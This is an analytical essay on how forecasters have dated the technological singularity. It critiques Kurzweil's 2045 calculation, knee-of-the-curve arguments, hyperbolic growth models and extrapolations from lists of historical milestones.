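The accelerating-change school holds that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much will change. Its strong version adds that progress follows smooth curves, which can be used to predict roughly when AI will arrive. The event-horizon school expects smarter minds to make the future stranger than most science fiction, and its strong version holds that this future is absolutely unpredictable. The intelligence-explosion school starts from Good's feedback loop. In its strong version, each improvement triggers more than one further improvement of similar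 size, like a nuclear chain reaction, and research comes to run at the speed of transistors instead of neurons.

Yudkowsky argued that the modest versions support one another, while the strong ones tend to conflict. For example, extending today's trend in computing past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 contradicts the event-horizon school, which denies that anyone can predict that far ahead. It also contradicts the explosion school, because superhuman researchers ought to speed the trend up. His argument seems right. A curve might give a good date for the first superhuman machine but be useless for predicting anything later.

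The strong event-horizon claim seems the least convincing of the three. Yudkowsky illustrates it with IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, whose moves nobody can predict without playing at its level. But even a beginner can predict the result of the game without predicting the moves.

Yudkowsky and Sandberg both assign Vinge to the event-horizon school, and Sandberg adds that Vinge's essay mixes several meanings. Vinge's window of 2005 to 2030, however, is for the creation of superhuman minds. He expected unpredictability to follow from that event but gave it no separate date.

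Sandberg's nine meanings include all three schools. For each one, the table adds what someone would have to observe to date it and what kind of date that would be.

| Meaning in Sandberg's list | What would date it | Kind of date |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Growth passes a rate or level chosen in advance | Threshold |
| Self-improving technology | New tools measurably shorten the wait for the next tools | Trend break |
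| Intelligence explosion | Machines design better machines, and the gains don't shrink | Trend break |
| Emergence of superintelligence | A system outperforms the best people on an agreed range of tasks | Event |
| Prediction horizon | Methods of forecasting that used to work begin to fail | Event, recognised afterwards |
| Phase transition | A new form of organisation takes over from the old one | Event, recognised afterwards |
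| Complexity disaster | A crisis ends the old pattern of growth for good | Trend break |
| Inflection point | Yearly gains peak and begin to fall | Inflection point |
| Infinite progress | Nothing observable | Blow-up of a fitted curve |

Some of these meanings can apply without others. Sandberg describes a "linear takeover", in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line. If humans are at 100 on some scale and machines start at 10 and gain 2 points a year, machines pass humans after 45 years without any acceleration. Superintelligence would then have emerged without an intelligence explosion. An explosion that ran far enough, however, would produce superintelligence.

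Other meanings exclude each other. An inflection point rules out infinite progress, because a quantity that slows down towards a ceiling can't also reach infinity. Yudkowsky objected to the inflection point for a different reason, arguing that a definition alone isn't a thesis and that nobody had explained why the moment of fastest growth should matter.

A single meaning can also produce several dates. Under "complexity disaster", Sandberg lists a model in which a city's growth heads towards a blow-up until resources run short. Only a major innovation then prevents collapse, and it starts a new, shorter cycle. An observer could date each crisis, but only the fitted curve would have a final singularity.

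### Chalmers and "within centuries"

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) turned Good's argument into three premises and a conclusion. He uses "AI" for human-level artificial intelligence, "AI+" for intelligence above the human level, and "AI++" for intelligence at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
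3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ before too long.

Each step has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops intelligent systems from using their ability to design others. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades or years. The conclusion would still be true if AI++ arrived in 2250. In *When Is “Soon”?*, on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson contrasted these time limits with Yudkowsky's scenarios, in which a machine in a basement might grow powerful enough over a weekend to take over the world.

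The intervals are easier to test than the final date. If human-level AI arrived in 2050 and nothing better followed until 2200, the second premise would be false even though the conclusion might still come true. To check the argument, observers would need to date all three levels, which requires a measure of intelligence that works far above the human range.

The third premise has to account for shrinking gains, like those in the series that stopped at 21 percent. Chalmers assumes that, at least up to a point, a system's ability to design intelligent systems grows roughly in proportion to its own intelligence. The philosopher David Thorstad considers the growth assumptions behind the singularity implausible. If those assumptions are wrong, machines could still surpass human intelligence, which is all that Vinge's forecast requires.

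### Infinity as a definition

Vinge expected superhuman minds to create still better ones on ever shorter time scales. Whether that leads to infinity depends on details he left out. Moravec filled some of them in with equations that Sandberg summarises. Let X be the world's knowledge and suppose that computer speed V equals e^X. If unaided people add to knowledge at a constant rate, dX/dt = 1 and V grows exponentially. If computers do the research, then

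dX/dt = V = e^X,

so X = −ln(t* − t) and V = 1/(t* − t), which is a hyperbola with a blow-up at t*. Moravec thought the link between knowledge and speed was far too optimistic, but several weaker links also gave a blow-up. Kurzweil preferred a still weaker one, which gives double exponential growth and no infinity. All three men were trying to formalise the same idea.

The computer scientist Ed Felten rejects a literal infinity, writing in CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, on a Princeton University blog, that he knows of no theoretical basis for one. He adds that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially, and that even most faster-than-exponential growth would not produce an infinity.

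Felten's last point is correct, as the double exponential shows, but his claim about nature and society is too strong. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied under the post that the population growth rate had risen from 0.001 percent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1 percent. Felten's remark about theory also needs qualifying, because Moravec, Solomonoff and Kremer all built models with a finite-time singularity. However, nobody has given a reason to think that the conditions in such a model would hold until the blow-up date.

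Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, accepts that AI can't become infinite but defends using infinity to define the singularity. A "weak" singularity is the point where machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a "strong" one is where machine intelligence goes to infinity in finite time. People can argue about which level counts as superhuman, but a curve that goes to infinity passes every level anyone might choose, so they don't need to agree on one.

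Kendiukhov's model has two stages. Let A be the level of AI, set to 1 in 2019, and let I be the human level on the same scale. In the first stage, humans do the engineering and dA/dt = kIA, which gives exponential growth. Kendiukhov measures A by processor performance and assumes it doubles every 18 months, a continuous growth rate r of about 0.462 a year. Using a median estimate of the brain's computing power, he sets I at 100. AI then reaches the human level after ln(100)/0.462, or about 10 years.

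After that, AI does the engineering and takes the place of I in the equation:

dA/dt = kA², with k = r/I.

This is hyperbolic growth starting from A = I, so it becomes infinite after 1/(kI) = 1/r, or 2.2 years. The total is about 12 years, which gives 2031 when counted from 2019. Kendiukhov gives the date as "around 2030".

About ten of those twelve years pass before the weak singularity, so the date depends mainly on the comparison with humans that the strong definition was supposed to avoid. The estimates of brain power he cites range from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations a second, while he puts the best computers of the time at 10¹⁷. With the highest estimate, the same formula gives a blow-up in 2061, and with the lowest it gives one around 2004, which didn't happen.

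The strong definition can also exclude an enormous change. Kendiukhov shows that if the growth rate of AI rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, growth is double exponential and there is no strong singularity. Starting from his figures at the human level, such an AI would be about 2,800 times that level ten years later. Most people would call that a singularity, even though it doesn't meet his strong definition.

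Random variation makes the date even less certain. Kendiukhov simulated hyperbolic growth with random shocks, using settings for which the equation without shocks blows up after 20 periods (he gives 25). Growth blew up after about 26 periods in one run, 85 in another and 180 in a third. In some runs it did not blow up within the 200 periods he simulated. Strong shocks also made hyperbolic growth look exponential, so an observer might not be able to tell from the data that a blow-up was coming.

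Kendiukhov treats 2030 as a lower bound because human intelligence may be further ahead than he assumed, and because matching the brain's computing power doesn't guarantee matching its intelligence. He also concedes that growth curves alone aren't enough to determine how much AI would cause a change of regime. But defining the singularity by infinity was meant to avoid having to choose such a level. His definition is clear when applied to an equation, but nobody could use it to recognise the event.

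In his reply to Felten, Christiano suggested a more practical alternative. He agreed that growth rates can't rise forever, but asked whether there was still room for growth of 10 or 100 percent a year. Output would then double about every seven years or every year, respectively, and economists could date the change from ordinary statistics.

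## Kurzweil's knee of the curve and his date of 2045

The inventor Ray Kurzweil has given the best-known date for the singularity, 2045. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defines the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He wrote that technology was then "beginning to reach" the knee of the curve, the place where growth seems to turn sharply upwards.

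Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite, though so steep that they look "essentially vertical" to people who haven't merged with their machines. Neither claim therefore involves a blow-up date, and Kurzweil can't read his year off an equation as von Foerster did. He needs some other way to choose one.

### Becoming noticeable

Kurzweil defines the knee as "the stage at which an exponential trend becomes noticeable", and says the trend turns explosive soon afterwards. He gives the example of a lake owner whose lily pads double every few days. The pads cover less than 1 percent of the lake, so the owner goes on holiday, and when he returns they have covered all of it and killed his fish. Seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, enough to spread from 0.8 percent of the lake to all of it. A more watchful owner might have noticed them at 0.1 percent, three doublings earlier.

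*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives a real example. During the 1980s the internet grew from 20,000 to 80,000 nodes in two years, and the general public didn't notice. A decade later it grew from 20 million to 80 million, also in two years, and the public did notice. The growth rate was the same, two doublings in two years, but the second increase affected far more people.

In the 2005 book, Kurzweil placed two trends at the knee. One is the capacity of information technology, which he said doubled about every year. The other is the rate of "paradigm shift", or how often people replace one basic technical approach with another. He said this rate doubled every decade and supported the claim with a chart of historical milestones.

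### The geometry of the knee

Curvature measures how quickly a drawn line changes direction. For the exponential y = ae^(bt), the slope is s = abe^(bt) and the second derivative is bs, so the curvature is

bs/(1 + s²)^(3/2).

The curvature is small on the left, where the line is almost flat, and on the right, where it is almost vertical. Setting the curvature's derivative with respect to the slope s to zero gives 1 + s² = 3s², or s = 1/√2, so the plotted line bends most sharply where it climbs at about 35 degrees.

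The plotted slope depends on the units. Solving abe^(bt) = 1/√2 puts the knee at

t = (1/b) ln(1/(√2ab)).

Multiplying all the vertical values by ten replaces a with 10a and moves the knee earlier by ln(10)/b. For a quantity that doubles every year, b is ln 2, or 0.693, so the knee moves 3.3 years earlier. At that growth rate, measuring computer speed in thousands of calculations a second instead of millions moves the knee ten years earlier, though the computers are the same.

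Shifting an exponential sideways gives exactly the same curve as stretching it vertically, because ae^(b(t+h)) equals e^(bh) times ae^(bt). Any section of the curve therefore looks like any other once the axes are adjusted. In the preface to *Treatment of Experimental Data* (1943), Worthing and Geffner objected to writers who found significance in a "so-called knee of a curve" when its location depended on the writers' choice of scales.

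A fixed rule for choosing the scales doesn't solve the problem. In 2011, Satopää and colleagues published Kneedle, an algorithm for finding knees in measurements of computer systems. It rescales the data to fit a square with sides of length 1, then looks for the point farthest from the diagonal. On an exponential, this is where the rescaled slope equals 1. If the chart covers T years, that condition is

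e^(bt) = (e^(bT) − 1)/(bT),

which puts the knee very close to ln(bT)/b years before the right-hand edge. (The point of greatest curvature in the same square comes half a year earlier for a quantity that doubles yearly.) The knee now depends on where the chart begins and ends.

| Length of chart, for a quantity that doubles yearly | Position of the knee | Height there, as a share of the final value |
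|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Year 7.2 | 14% |
| 20 years | Year 16.2 | 7% |
| 30 years | Year 25.6 | 5% |
| 100 years | Year 93.9 | 1.4% |

If the 20-year and 30-year charts start together, the quantity is about 680 times as large at the second knee as at the first.

The knee on such charts always seems recent. A 20-year chart that ends in 2005 has its knee in early 2001, and one that ends in 2024 has it in early 2020. Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that humanity entered the "sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s. That is more than fifteen years after technology was supposed to be reaching its knee, and close to the knee on the chart that ends in 2024.

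On one chart covering a century, Kurzweil's two trends have different knees. The quantity that doubles every year bends around year 94, and the one that doubles every decade bends around year 72. He also describes the singularity as a "nearly vertical" phase, but where that phase falls also depends on which years the chart covers. A 20-year chart of yearly doublings climbs at 86 degrees by its right-hand edge, whichever 20 years it covers.

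### Where a knee is real

Some graphs do have a meaningful knee. On a graph of money gained against money spent, with both in dollars, a slope of 1 marks the point where spending another dollar stops paying for itself. Changing both axes to cents doesn't move that point. Time and computing power have no common unit, so the point where the slope is 1 depends on the units chosen and has no special meaning.

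A curve also has a real knee where two different slopes meet. In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil says that computer speed per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing. A plain exponential is a single straight line on a logarithmic chart, but if each of these changes happened abruptly, the chart would show straight lines meeting at corners. Changing the units would shift the lines up or down but leave the corners at the same dates. Statisticians look for such corners, called trend breaks, with segmented fits.

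Kurzweil may have meant "noticeable" to refer to what people notice, with the drawing only as an illustration. That seems a fair reading, and naming a level that matters, such as one household in ten owning a computer, would make it precise. The level would be the same on any chart, but the knee would then be the date when ownership crosses a chosen threshold. If ownership doubles yearly, choosing 10 percent instead of 1 percent moves that date 3.3 years later, the same shift that a tenfold change of units produced. Growth is also no faster in percentage terms after the crossing than before. Kurzweil's 2005 definition didn't specify a level, so nobody can check whether technology was reaching the knee.

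### The equations behind the forecast

The book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, contains Kurzweil's growth model. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

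Together these give dW/dt = c₁c₂W, so W = W₀e^(c₁c₂t). This is ordinary exponential growth.

Since his data showed doubling times getting shorter, he added spending. Let N = c₃e^(c₄t) be the resources people devote to computing, and let knowledge grow in proportion to N times V. Then

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W,

and the solution is a double exponential, with W₀ a constant:

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)].

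The percentage growth rate of W in this model is c₁c₂N, which is proportional to spending. The acceleration comes entirely from the assumption that budgets grow by a fixed percentage every year. If budgets levelled off, the doubling time would stop shrinking and growth would be exponential again.

Budgets might also depend on the technology itself. Kurzweil writes that the growing power of technology makes the economy grow, and a richer economy can buy more computers. If spending N were proportional to knowledge W, the equation would become dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃W², whose solution is a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a finite date. Whether the model reaches infinity therefore depends on whether spending is a function of time or of knowledge.

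Kurzweil knew about the infinite cases. The appendix includes the equation dW/dt = W^a and notes that for any a above 1 it has a finite-time singularity at some time T:

W = W₀/(T − t)^(1/(a−1)).

A quantity that starts at 1 blows up at time T = 1/(a − 1), which is 1 unit of time if a is 2, 10 if a is 1.1 and 100 if a is 1.01. Kurzweil also gives the equation dW/dt = C^W, with C above 1. Its solution blows up at t = 1/ln C if W starts at zero. Moravec's equation for computers that do their own research is the case where C equals e.

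Kurzweil rejects these forms because infinite knowledge is hard to imagine when matter and energy appear to be finite, and because the trends so far match a double exponential. The first reason does little to rule them out, since a double exponential also passes every finite limit eventually, and a hyperbola can describe growth well for a long time before a limit stops it, as it did with world population. The second is better, provided that the data keep bending upwards.

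In place of W² he proposes a term of the form W ln W, which he takes from the value of networks. Bob Metcalfe, the inventor of Ethernet, valued a network of n users in proportion to n². Kurzweil finds this too high, because if the internet doubled in size, its value to him would rise but wouldn't double. He takes the value to each user as log n, which makes the total n log n. The growth equation is then

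dW/dt = W + W ln W,

for which he prints the solution W = exp(e^t). That function solves dW/dt = W ln W, without the extra W. Writing u for ln W turns the full equation into du/dt = 1 + u, so the correct solution is W = exp(Ce^t − 1), where the starting value fixes C. It is still a double exponential, so the slip does no harm.

The argument about networks is much weaker than the algebra. Using Metcalfe's rule instead would give a term in W², and knowledge would then become infinite at a finite date. Whether the model has such a date depends on an informal judgement about how much one person gains from a bigger internet.

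Kurzweil accepts that growth has limits. In his 2001 essay, he argued that each technology follows an S-curve and that a new one takes over as the old one levels off, which keeps the overall trend exponential. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to take over. He thought the ultimate limits of matter and energy would constrain growth only in "a couple of centuries". The overall curve would then level off too, with an inflection point long after 2045.

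### Twenty years of progress in fourteen, then seven

Some of Kurzweil's examples suggest a hyperbola more than his equations do. He wrote in 2005 that the world would make twenty years of progress, at the rate of the year 2000, in the fourteen years to 2014, and then "do the same again in only seven years". If each further twenty years of progress took half as long as the last, the periods would add up to 28 years, and progress would become infinite in 2028.

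Kurzweil's rule that the rate of progress doubles every decade gives a different series of waits. The first four blocks of progress, each equal to twenty years at the starting rate, take 12.5, 6.6, 4.5 and 3.4 years. These waits shrink too slowly for the rule to give a date at which progress becomes infinite.

He also wrote that the world would see a century of progress in 25 years. This is correct if each decade's progress is calculated at the rate reached by the end of that decade. Ten years at double speed, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly, a century of progress takes about 30 years.

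### Fitting the price of computing

To get calendar dates, Kurzweil fitted a double exponential to the calculating machines of the twentieth century. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys in year Y, then

S = 10^(6.00 × (20.40/6.00)^((Y − 1900)/100) − 11.00).

The formula gives 10^(−5) calculations a second for 1900, or one every 28 hours, and about 2.5 billion a second for 2000. Its doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 1.2 years in 2000 and 0.9 years in 2023.

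Kurzweil puts the human brain at 10^16 calculations per second and the human race at ten billion brains, or 10^26. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* then gives three threshold dates:

- around 2023, $1,000 buys the computing power of one human brain
- around 2037, one cent buys it
- around 2049, $1,000 buys the computing power of the whole human race

In an interview-style summary, Kurzweil (2005), in *A singularity q + a*, gives 2020 for the first of these.

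The brain estimate is very uncertain. In the appendix, a detailed simulation of every neuron and connection requires 10^19 calculations per second, a thousand times more. With that figure, the formula gives a first date of about 2031 instead of 2023. Kurzweil argued in 2001 that even errors of several orders of magnitude would shift his dates by only a few years. That is true of his formula, in which doublings come ever faster, but the shift is larger if doublings don't speed up.

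Computing power per dollar has grown more slowly than Kurzweil's formula predicted, according to his own later figures. The formula implies a rise of about 220,000-fold between 2005 and 2023. His 2024 book gives a rise of about 11,200-fold after inflation, and a doubling time of about sixteen months. The old and new series may not include comparable machines, so the twentyfold gap is approximate. But the doubling time was supposed to fall from about a year to eleven months, and it appears to have lengthened.

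His description of the curve has also changed. In 2001 he wrote that he plotted 49 machines on a logarithmic scale, expecting a straight line, and got another exponential. Speaking to Science Friday about his 2024 book, he called the trend "an absolutely straight line on a logarithmic graph". A straight line would remove his main evidence for a double exponential, and so for the faster doublings that his dates in the 2040s depend on.

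### How he arrived at 2045

Kurzweil explains the date in one sentence of the 2005 summary. He expects the machine intelligence built in 2045 to be a billion times as powerful as everyone alive in 2005 combined. *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), by the forecasting project AI Impacts, reconstructs the calculation from the book roughly as follows.

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second.
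2. The world will spend about a trillion dollars a year on computing by 2030.
3. A trillion dollars is a billion times $1,000, so the computers made each year will add at least 10^26 calculations per second. Kurzweil gives a range of 10^26 to 10^29.
4. All living human brains together perform about 10^26, so by then each year's new computers will roughly match humanity.
5. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26 calculations per second, and a year's new computers will add 10^35, a billion times the human total.
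6. The change in the early 2030s will not be profound enough to count as the singularity, but the one in the mid-2040s will be.

The first five steps are arithmetic on a trend, and the sixth is a judgement about how much change is enough.

Reaching 10^35 by 2045 requires very fast growth. Starting from 10^26 takes 30 doublings, and if "early 2030s" means 2032, they have to fit into 13 years, or one about every five months. Starting from 10^29, the top of Kurzweil's range, takes one doubling about every eight months, close to the pace his formula reaches in the 2040s. At the yearly doubling he describes elsewhere, he says a billionfold increase takes 30 years.

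The formula gives a way to calculate how much the date depends on the threshold and the pace. The table uses constant spending of a trillion dollars a year. The last two columns start from the formula's value for 2005 and keep the doubling time fixed.

| Yearly output of computing power, compared with all human brains | Kurzweil's formula | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
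| Equal | 2026 | 2026 | 2033 |
| A thousand times | 2034 | 2036 | 2046 |
| A million times | 2042 | 2046 | 2060 |
| A billion times | 2049 | 2056 | 2073 |

In the bottom row, $1,000 buys computing power equal to that of the human race, a level the appendix dates to 2049. The book therefore gives two dates, four years apart, for essentially the same threshold. By the formula, the computers made in 2045 would have about 24 million times the power of all human brains, well short of a billion times.

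A factor of a thousand is almost exactly ten doublings, so lowering the threshold from a billion to a million makes the date ten years earlier if computing power doubles every year, 13 years earlier if it doubles every sixteen months, and seven years earlier under the formula. There is no reason to prefer one of these thresholds over another, yet the choice alone can move the estimated date of the singularity by a decade.

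AI Impacts questions why Kurzweil sets the level at a billion. The number makes some sense as an upper bound, since something disruptive should have happened by then. But it is unclear why adding machine intelligence equal to all of humanity's every year, in the early 2030s, wouldn't already cause a profound transformation. Kurzweil could answer that people need time to absorb new technology, but that would only justify a delay and wouldn't explain the choice of one billion.

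AI Impacts also points out that the calculation counts the computers made in a year (a flow), when a comparison with living brains should count all the computers in use (a stock). This matters less, because counting the stock would make the date at most one year earlier. If output doubles every year and no computer ever wears out, the stock is (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...) times the latest year's output, or twice that output.

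Software is a more serious gap. Kurzweil agreed that computing power was necessary but not enough, and he expected the software to come from reverse-engineering the brain. He argued that the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases were doubling every year, and that working models followed soon after the data. AI Impacts replies that he never compared this progress with the hardware trend or measured it in years, so the software might not be ready in time. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen disputed that understanding of the brain grows exponentially, which is a good objection because twice as many brain scans don't necessarily bring twice as much insight.

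Kurzweil's timing has proved more accurate than his reasoning. In 2005 he expected effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s, based on a region-by-region understanding of the brain. Capable software did arrive in the 2020s, but without that understanding. GPT-4 and Gemini, which he praised in his 2024 book, are large language models that learned mostly from huge amounts of text and other data.

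### Fixed dates, changing criteria

Kurzweil has a separate date for human-level AI, 2029. He first gave it in a 1999 book, as the year by which a machine would pass the Turing test. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor have a bet on the prediction, under rules that Kurzweil describes as much harder than other versions of the test.

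In 2024 Kurzweil told Science Friday that he saw no reason to change the date, although "it probably will happen sooner than that". He repeated the date in a conversation with the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in January 2026. According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, he said that people wouldn't really be convinced in 2026 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived, but might be in 2027 or 2028.

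Kurzweil has made his test for 2029 stricter. According to *The Singularity Countdown*, Lifeboat Foundation's summary of the January conversation, he said that passing the Turing test only requires matching an ordinary person. His new definition of AGI requires expertise in thousands of fields and the ability to combine insights from them. He had already written in his 2024 book that a machine would have to hide some of its abilities to pass the Turing test, because solving any mathematics problem instantly would give it away.

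The growth in intelligence that Kurzweil uses as his criterion for 2045 has shrunk. IEET's *Ray Kurzweil on the Coming Singularity* (2011) has the intelligence of the human-machine civilization growing a billionfold by that year. Futurism's *Ray Kurzweil claims singularity will happen by 2045* quotes him using the same number for people who merge with AI. By 2024, Kurzweil wrote that people would extend their minds "many millions-fold" by 2045, and a profile in the NZ Herald that year also put the figure in the millions. Lifeboat Foundation gives the 2026 figure as a thousandfold.

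These numbers don't all measure the same thing. The 2005 figure of a billion compared one year's new computers with all of humanity, while the later figures describe how much human minds gain by merging with machines. The numbers in a podcast summary may also be imprecise. But if intelligence means computing power, as it does in the original calculation, lowering the figure from a billion to a thousand removes 20 doublings and should make the date 20 years earlier, at one doubling a year.

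Kurzweil still predicts 2045. "I'm sticking with that prediction," he told Science Friday when the interviewer asked about the date. The lower figure happens to fit the slower growth he now reports, because in the table, growth that doubles every sixteen months reaches a thousandfold in 2046.

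## Dates from the shrinking gaps between historical milestones

Some forecasters date the singularity by listing major events, from the origin of life to the computer, and measuring the gap from each event to the next. If the gaps keep shrinking by the same factor, the forecaster can calculate the date when they reach zero. Kurzweil used such a list as evidence that change is accelerating, but he based his date of 2045 on computing power. Others have used similar lists to get dates between 1981 and 2058.

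### Adding up the gaps

Suppose the events on a list happened in 1800, 1900, 1950 and 1975. The gaps are 100, 50 and 25 years. If every later gap is also half the one before, the gaps add up to 100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + ... = 200 years. Infinitely many events would then happen before the year 2000, which is the list's blow-up date.

More generally, if each gap is shorter than the last by a factor α and the first lasts g years, the gaps add up to g/(1 − 1/α) years. The Russian physicist Alexander Panov found a factor of 2.67 for a list of 20 "phase transitions" that begins with the origin of life, 4 billion years ago. Dividing by 2.67 gives 1.5 billion years ago, his date for the build-up of oxygen in the atmosphere. Dividing again gives 560 million, within his range for the Cambrian explosion, when the main groups of animals appeared. Not every event fits this well. Using the whole list, Panov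 calculated that the sequence would end in 2004.

On such a list, the gap after each event is a fixed fraction of the time left until the blow-up date, t*. The number of events per year is therefore C/(t* − t), where C is a constant. This is a hyperbola, like von Foerster's curve for population.

### The Countdown chart

In his chart "Countdown to Singularity", Kurzweil plotted the time from each event to the next against how long ago the event happened, with both axes logarithmic. The points lie close to a straight line. The gaps shrink from two billion years, between the origin of life and the first complex cells, to fourteen years, between the personal computer and the World Wide Web.

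Kurzweil wrote that the line didn't depend on his choice of events. To show this, he plotted fifteen lists together, including ones from the astronomer Carl Sagan, the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History. The physicist Theodore Modis had already grouped 302 events from such lists into 28 "canonical milestones", running from the Big Bang to the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. Kurzweil plotted those too and got much the same line.

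Kurzweil's rule that the rate of major change doubles every decade can't have held for long. Modis's list of milestones has a gap of 45 years after 1950, the date it gives for DNA, the transistor and nuclear energy combined. If the rate had doubled every decade, the typical gap a century earlier would have been about a thousand times longer, or 46,000 years. Modis's list has a gap of 125 years after the Industrial Revolution.

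A straight line on Kurzweil's chart means hyperbolic growth in the rate of events. Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, found it odd that Kurzweil had missed this, since a few pages later Kurzweil's book uses the hyperbola y = 1/x to explain a mathematical singularity.

### A line that always ends today

Kurzweil's chart measures time backwards from the present. If the line has a slope of 1, each gap is a fixed fraction of the event's age, say half. A 100-year-old event is then followed by a gap of 50 years, and a 10-year-old event by a gap of 5. The gap reaches zero at age zero, which is the day someone drew the chart, so the gaps on a similar chart drawn in 1900 would reach zero in 1900.

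The same line can appear even when nothing is accelerating. Suppose an equally important event happens every year, but a historian remembers only three from each tenfold stretch of the past: three from between 10 and 100 years ago, three from between 100 and 1,000, and so on. If those three are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each gap is 54 percent of the older event's age, and the chart shows a perfect straight line with a slope of 1. Modis's milestones run from 15.5 billion years ago to 5 years ago, or about nine and a half tenfold stretches, so he has just under three for each.

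In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) raised the objection against his own data that people remember recent events better than distant ones. He thought this alone could explain the shrinking gaps. Someone had told him to include Facebook because it was as important as the internet. He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether people a thousand years from now will know what the internet was.

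### Do the lists share a bias?

Kurzweil replies to such doubts that different lists show the same acceleration, but the lists are less independent than his chart suggests. Two of the fifteen carry Modis's name. Modis says only twelve of the fifteen he worked with were independent. The biochemist Paul Boyer gave him one without dates, which Modis added, and another consisted of Modis's own guesses. He says the other twelve heavily influenced both. One source was an assignment that a biology professor had posted online for a class.

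Even fully independent lists could share a bias, because their compilers were all looking back from roughly the same time. Combining the lists reduces errors that differ between compilers, but it doesn't remove an error that they all make.

Korotayev offers a better test by comparing Modis's list with Panov's. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, neither knew of the other's project, and they had no sources in common (18 of Panov's 30 were Russian works). Only one event, the origin of life, has roughly the same name and date in both lists. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Yet the gaps between milestones shrink in almost the same way in both lists.

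Korotayev, who says he seriously doubted both lists at first, concludes that evolution on Earth follows a simple mathematical law. His comparison rules out copying, but two people who choose different events may still get the same spacing because of how people choose. Both lists date from within a few years of 2000, so a shared habit of remembering recent events in more detail would also produce this result.

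Old lists of milestones would make a clearer test. Extrapolating the gaps in a list written in 1800 should give a date in the 2020s if change really is accelerating towards then, but a date around 1800 if the pattern arises because people remember more recent events than old ones.

Acceleration may still be real. World population grew ever faster until the 1960s, and that finding doesn't depend on which events a historian considers important. But it covers only the human part of the record, while the lists of milestones go back billions of years.

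### Fitting the end date

Korotayev avoided assuming that the gaps end in the present. He converted each gap into a rate (one divided by the gap in years) and searched for the end date that gave the best fit. The results, with y as the number of milestones per year, were:

- y = 2.054/(2029 − t)^1.003 for Modis's list, with R² = 0.9989
- y = 1.886/(2027 − t)^1.01 for Panov's list, with R² = 0.9991

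R² is the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for. Both exponents are so close to 1 that Korotayev drops them. The first formula then gives about one milestone per century around 1829 and one per millennium around the year 29. Von Foerster's population curve had an exponent of 0.99 and a blow-up date that also rounds to 2027, and Korotayev doubts that this is a coincidence.

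The high R² values are very weak evidence for the date, because Modis's gaps range from 45 years to 6 billion years and a curve can account for nearly all of that variation without getting the last few decades right. Refitting his list with the end date fixed at 2000 gives an R² of 0.9986, and fixing it at 2050 gives 0.9988. The year 2000, the end date expected under the memory explanation, therefore fits almost as well as 2029.

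Rearranging the simplified formula shows which events determine the date. The end date implied by a single gap is the year of the earlier event plus 2.054 times the gap.

| Milestone in Modis's list | Year | Gap to the next (years) | End date implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel, writing | 2907 BCE | 2,470 | 2166 |
| Greek city states, Buddha | 437 BCE | 997 | 1611 |
| Fall of Rome, invention of zero | 560 | 901 | 2411 |
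| Renaissance, printing press | 1461 | 314 | 2106 |
| Industrial Revolution | 1775 | 125 | 2032 |
| Modern physics, electricity | 1900 | 50 | 2003 |
| DNA, transistor, nuclear energy | 1950 | 45 | 2042 |

Only the last three gaps give dates within a few decades of 2029. The billions of years of earlier history help establish the curve's shape but barely affect the date.

### Reading the date as a slowdown

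Taken literally, the formula for Modis's list requires about five new milestones between 2000 and late 2026. Another twelve, each comparable to the Industrial Revolution, would arrive between one year and one day before the singularity.

Korotayev interprets the blow-up date as a sign of an inflection point, after which the pace of change slows. His main evidence is that world population left its own hyperbola in the early 1970s, decades before that date. He thinks the wider slowdown has also begun. Another Russian researcher, Sergey Grinchenko, had calculated that the singularity occurred in 1981 and treated the years since as a period of deceleration.

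Nazaretyan (2017), in *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, expects a crucial global turning point near the middle of the century and says that Australian, Russian and American researchers calculated it independently. Korotayev replies that the Australian, Graeme Snooks, never calculated a singularity, that the American, Kurzweil, never extrapolated the curve mathematically, and that the Russian, Panov, arrived at 2004.

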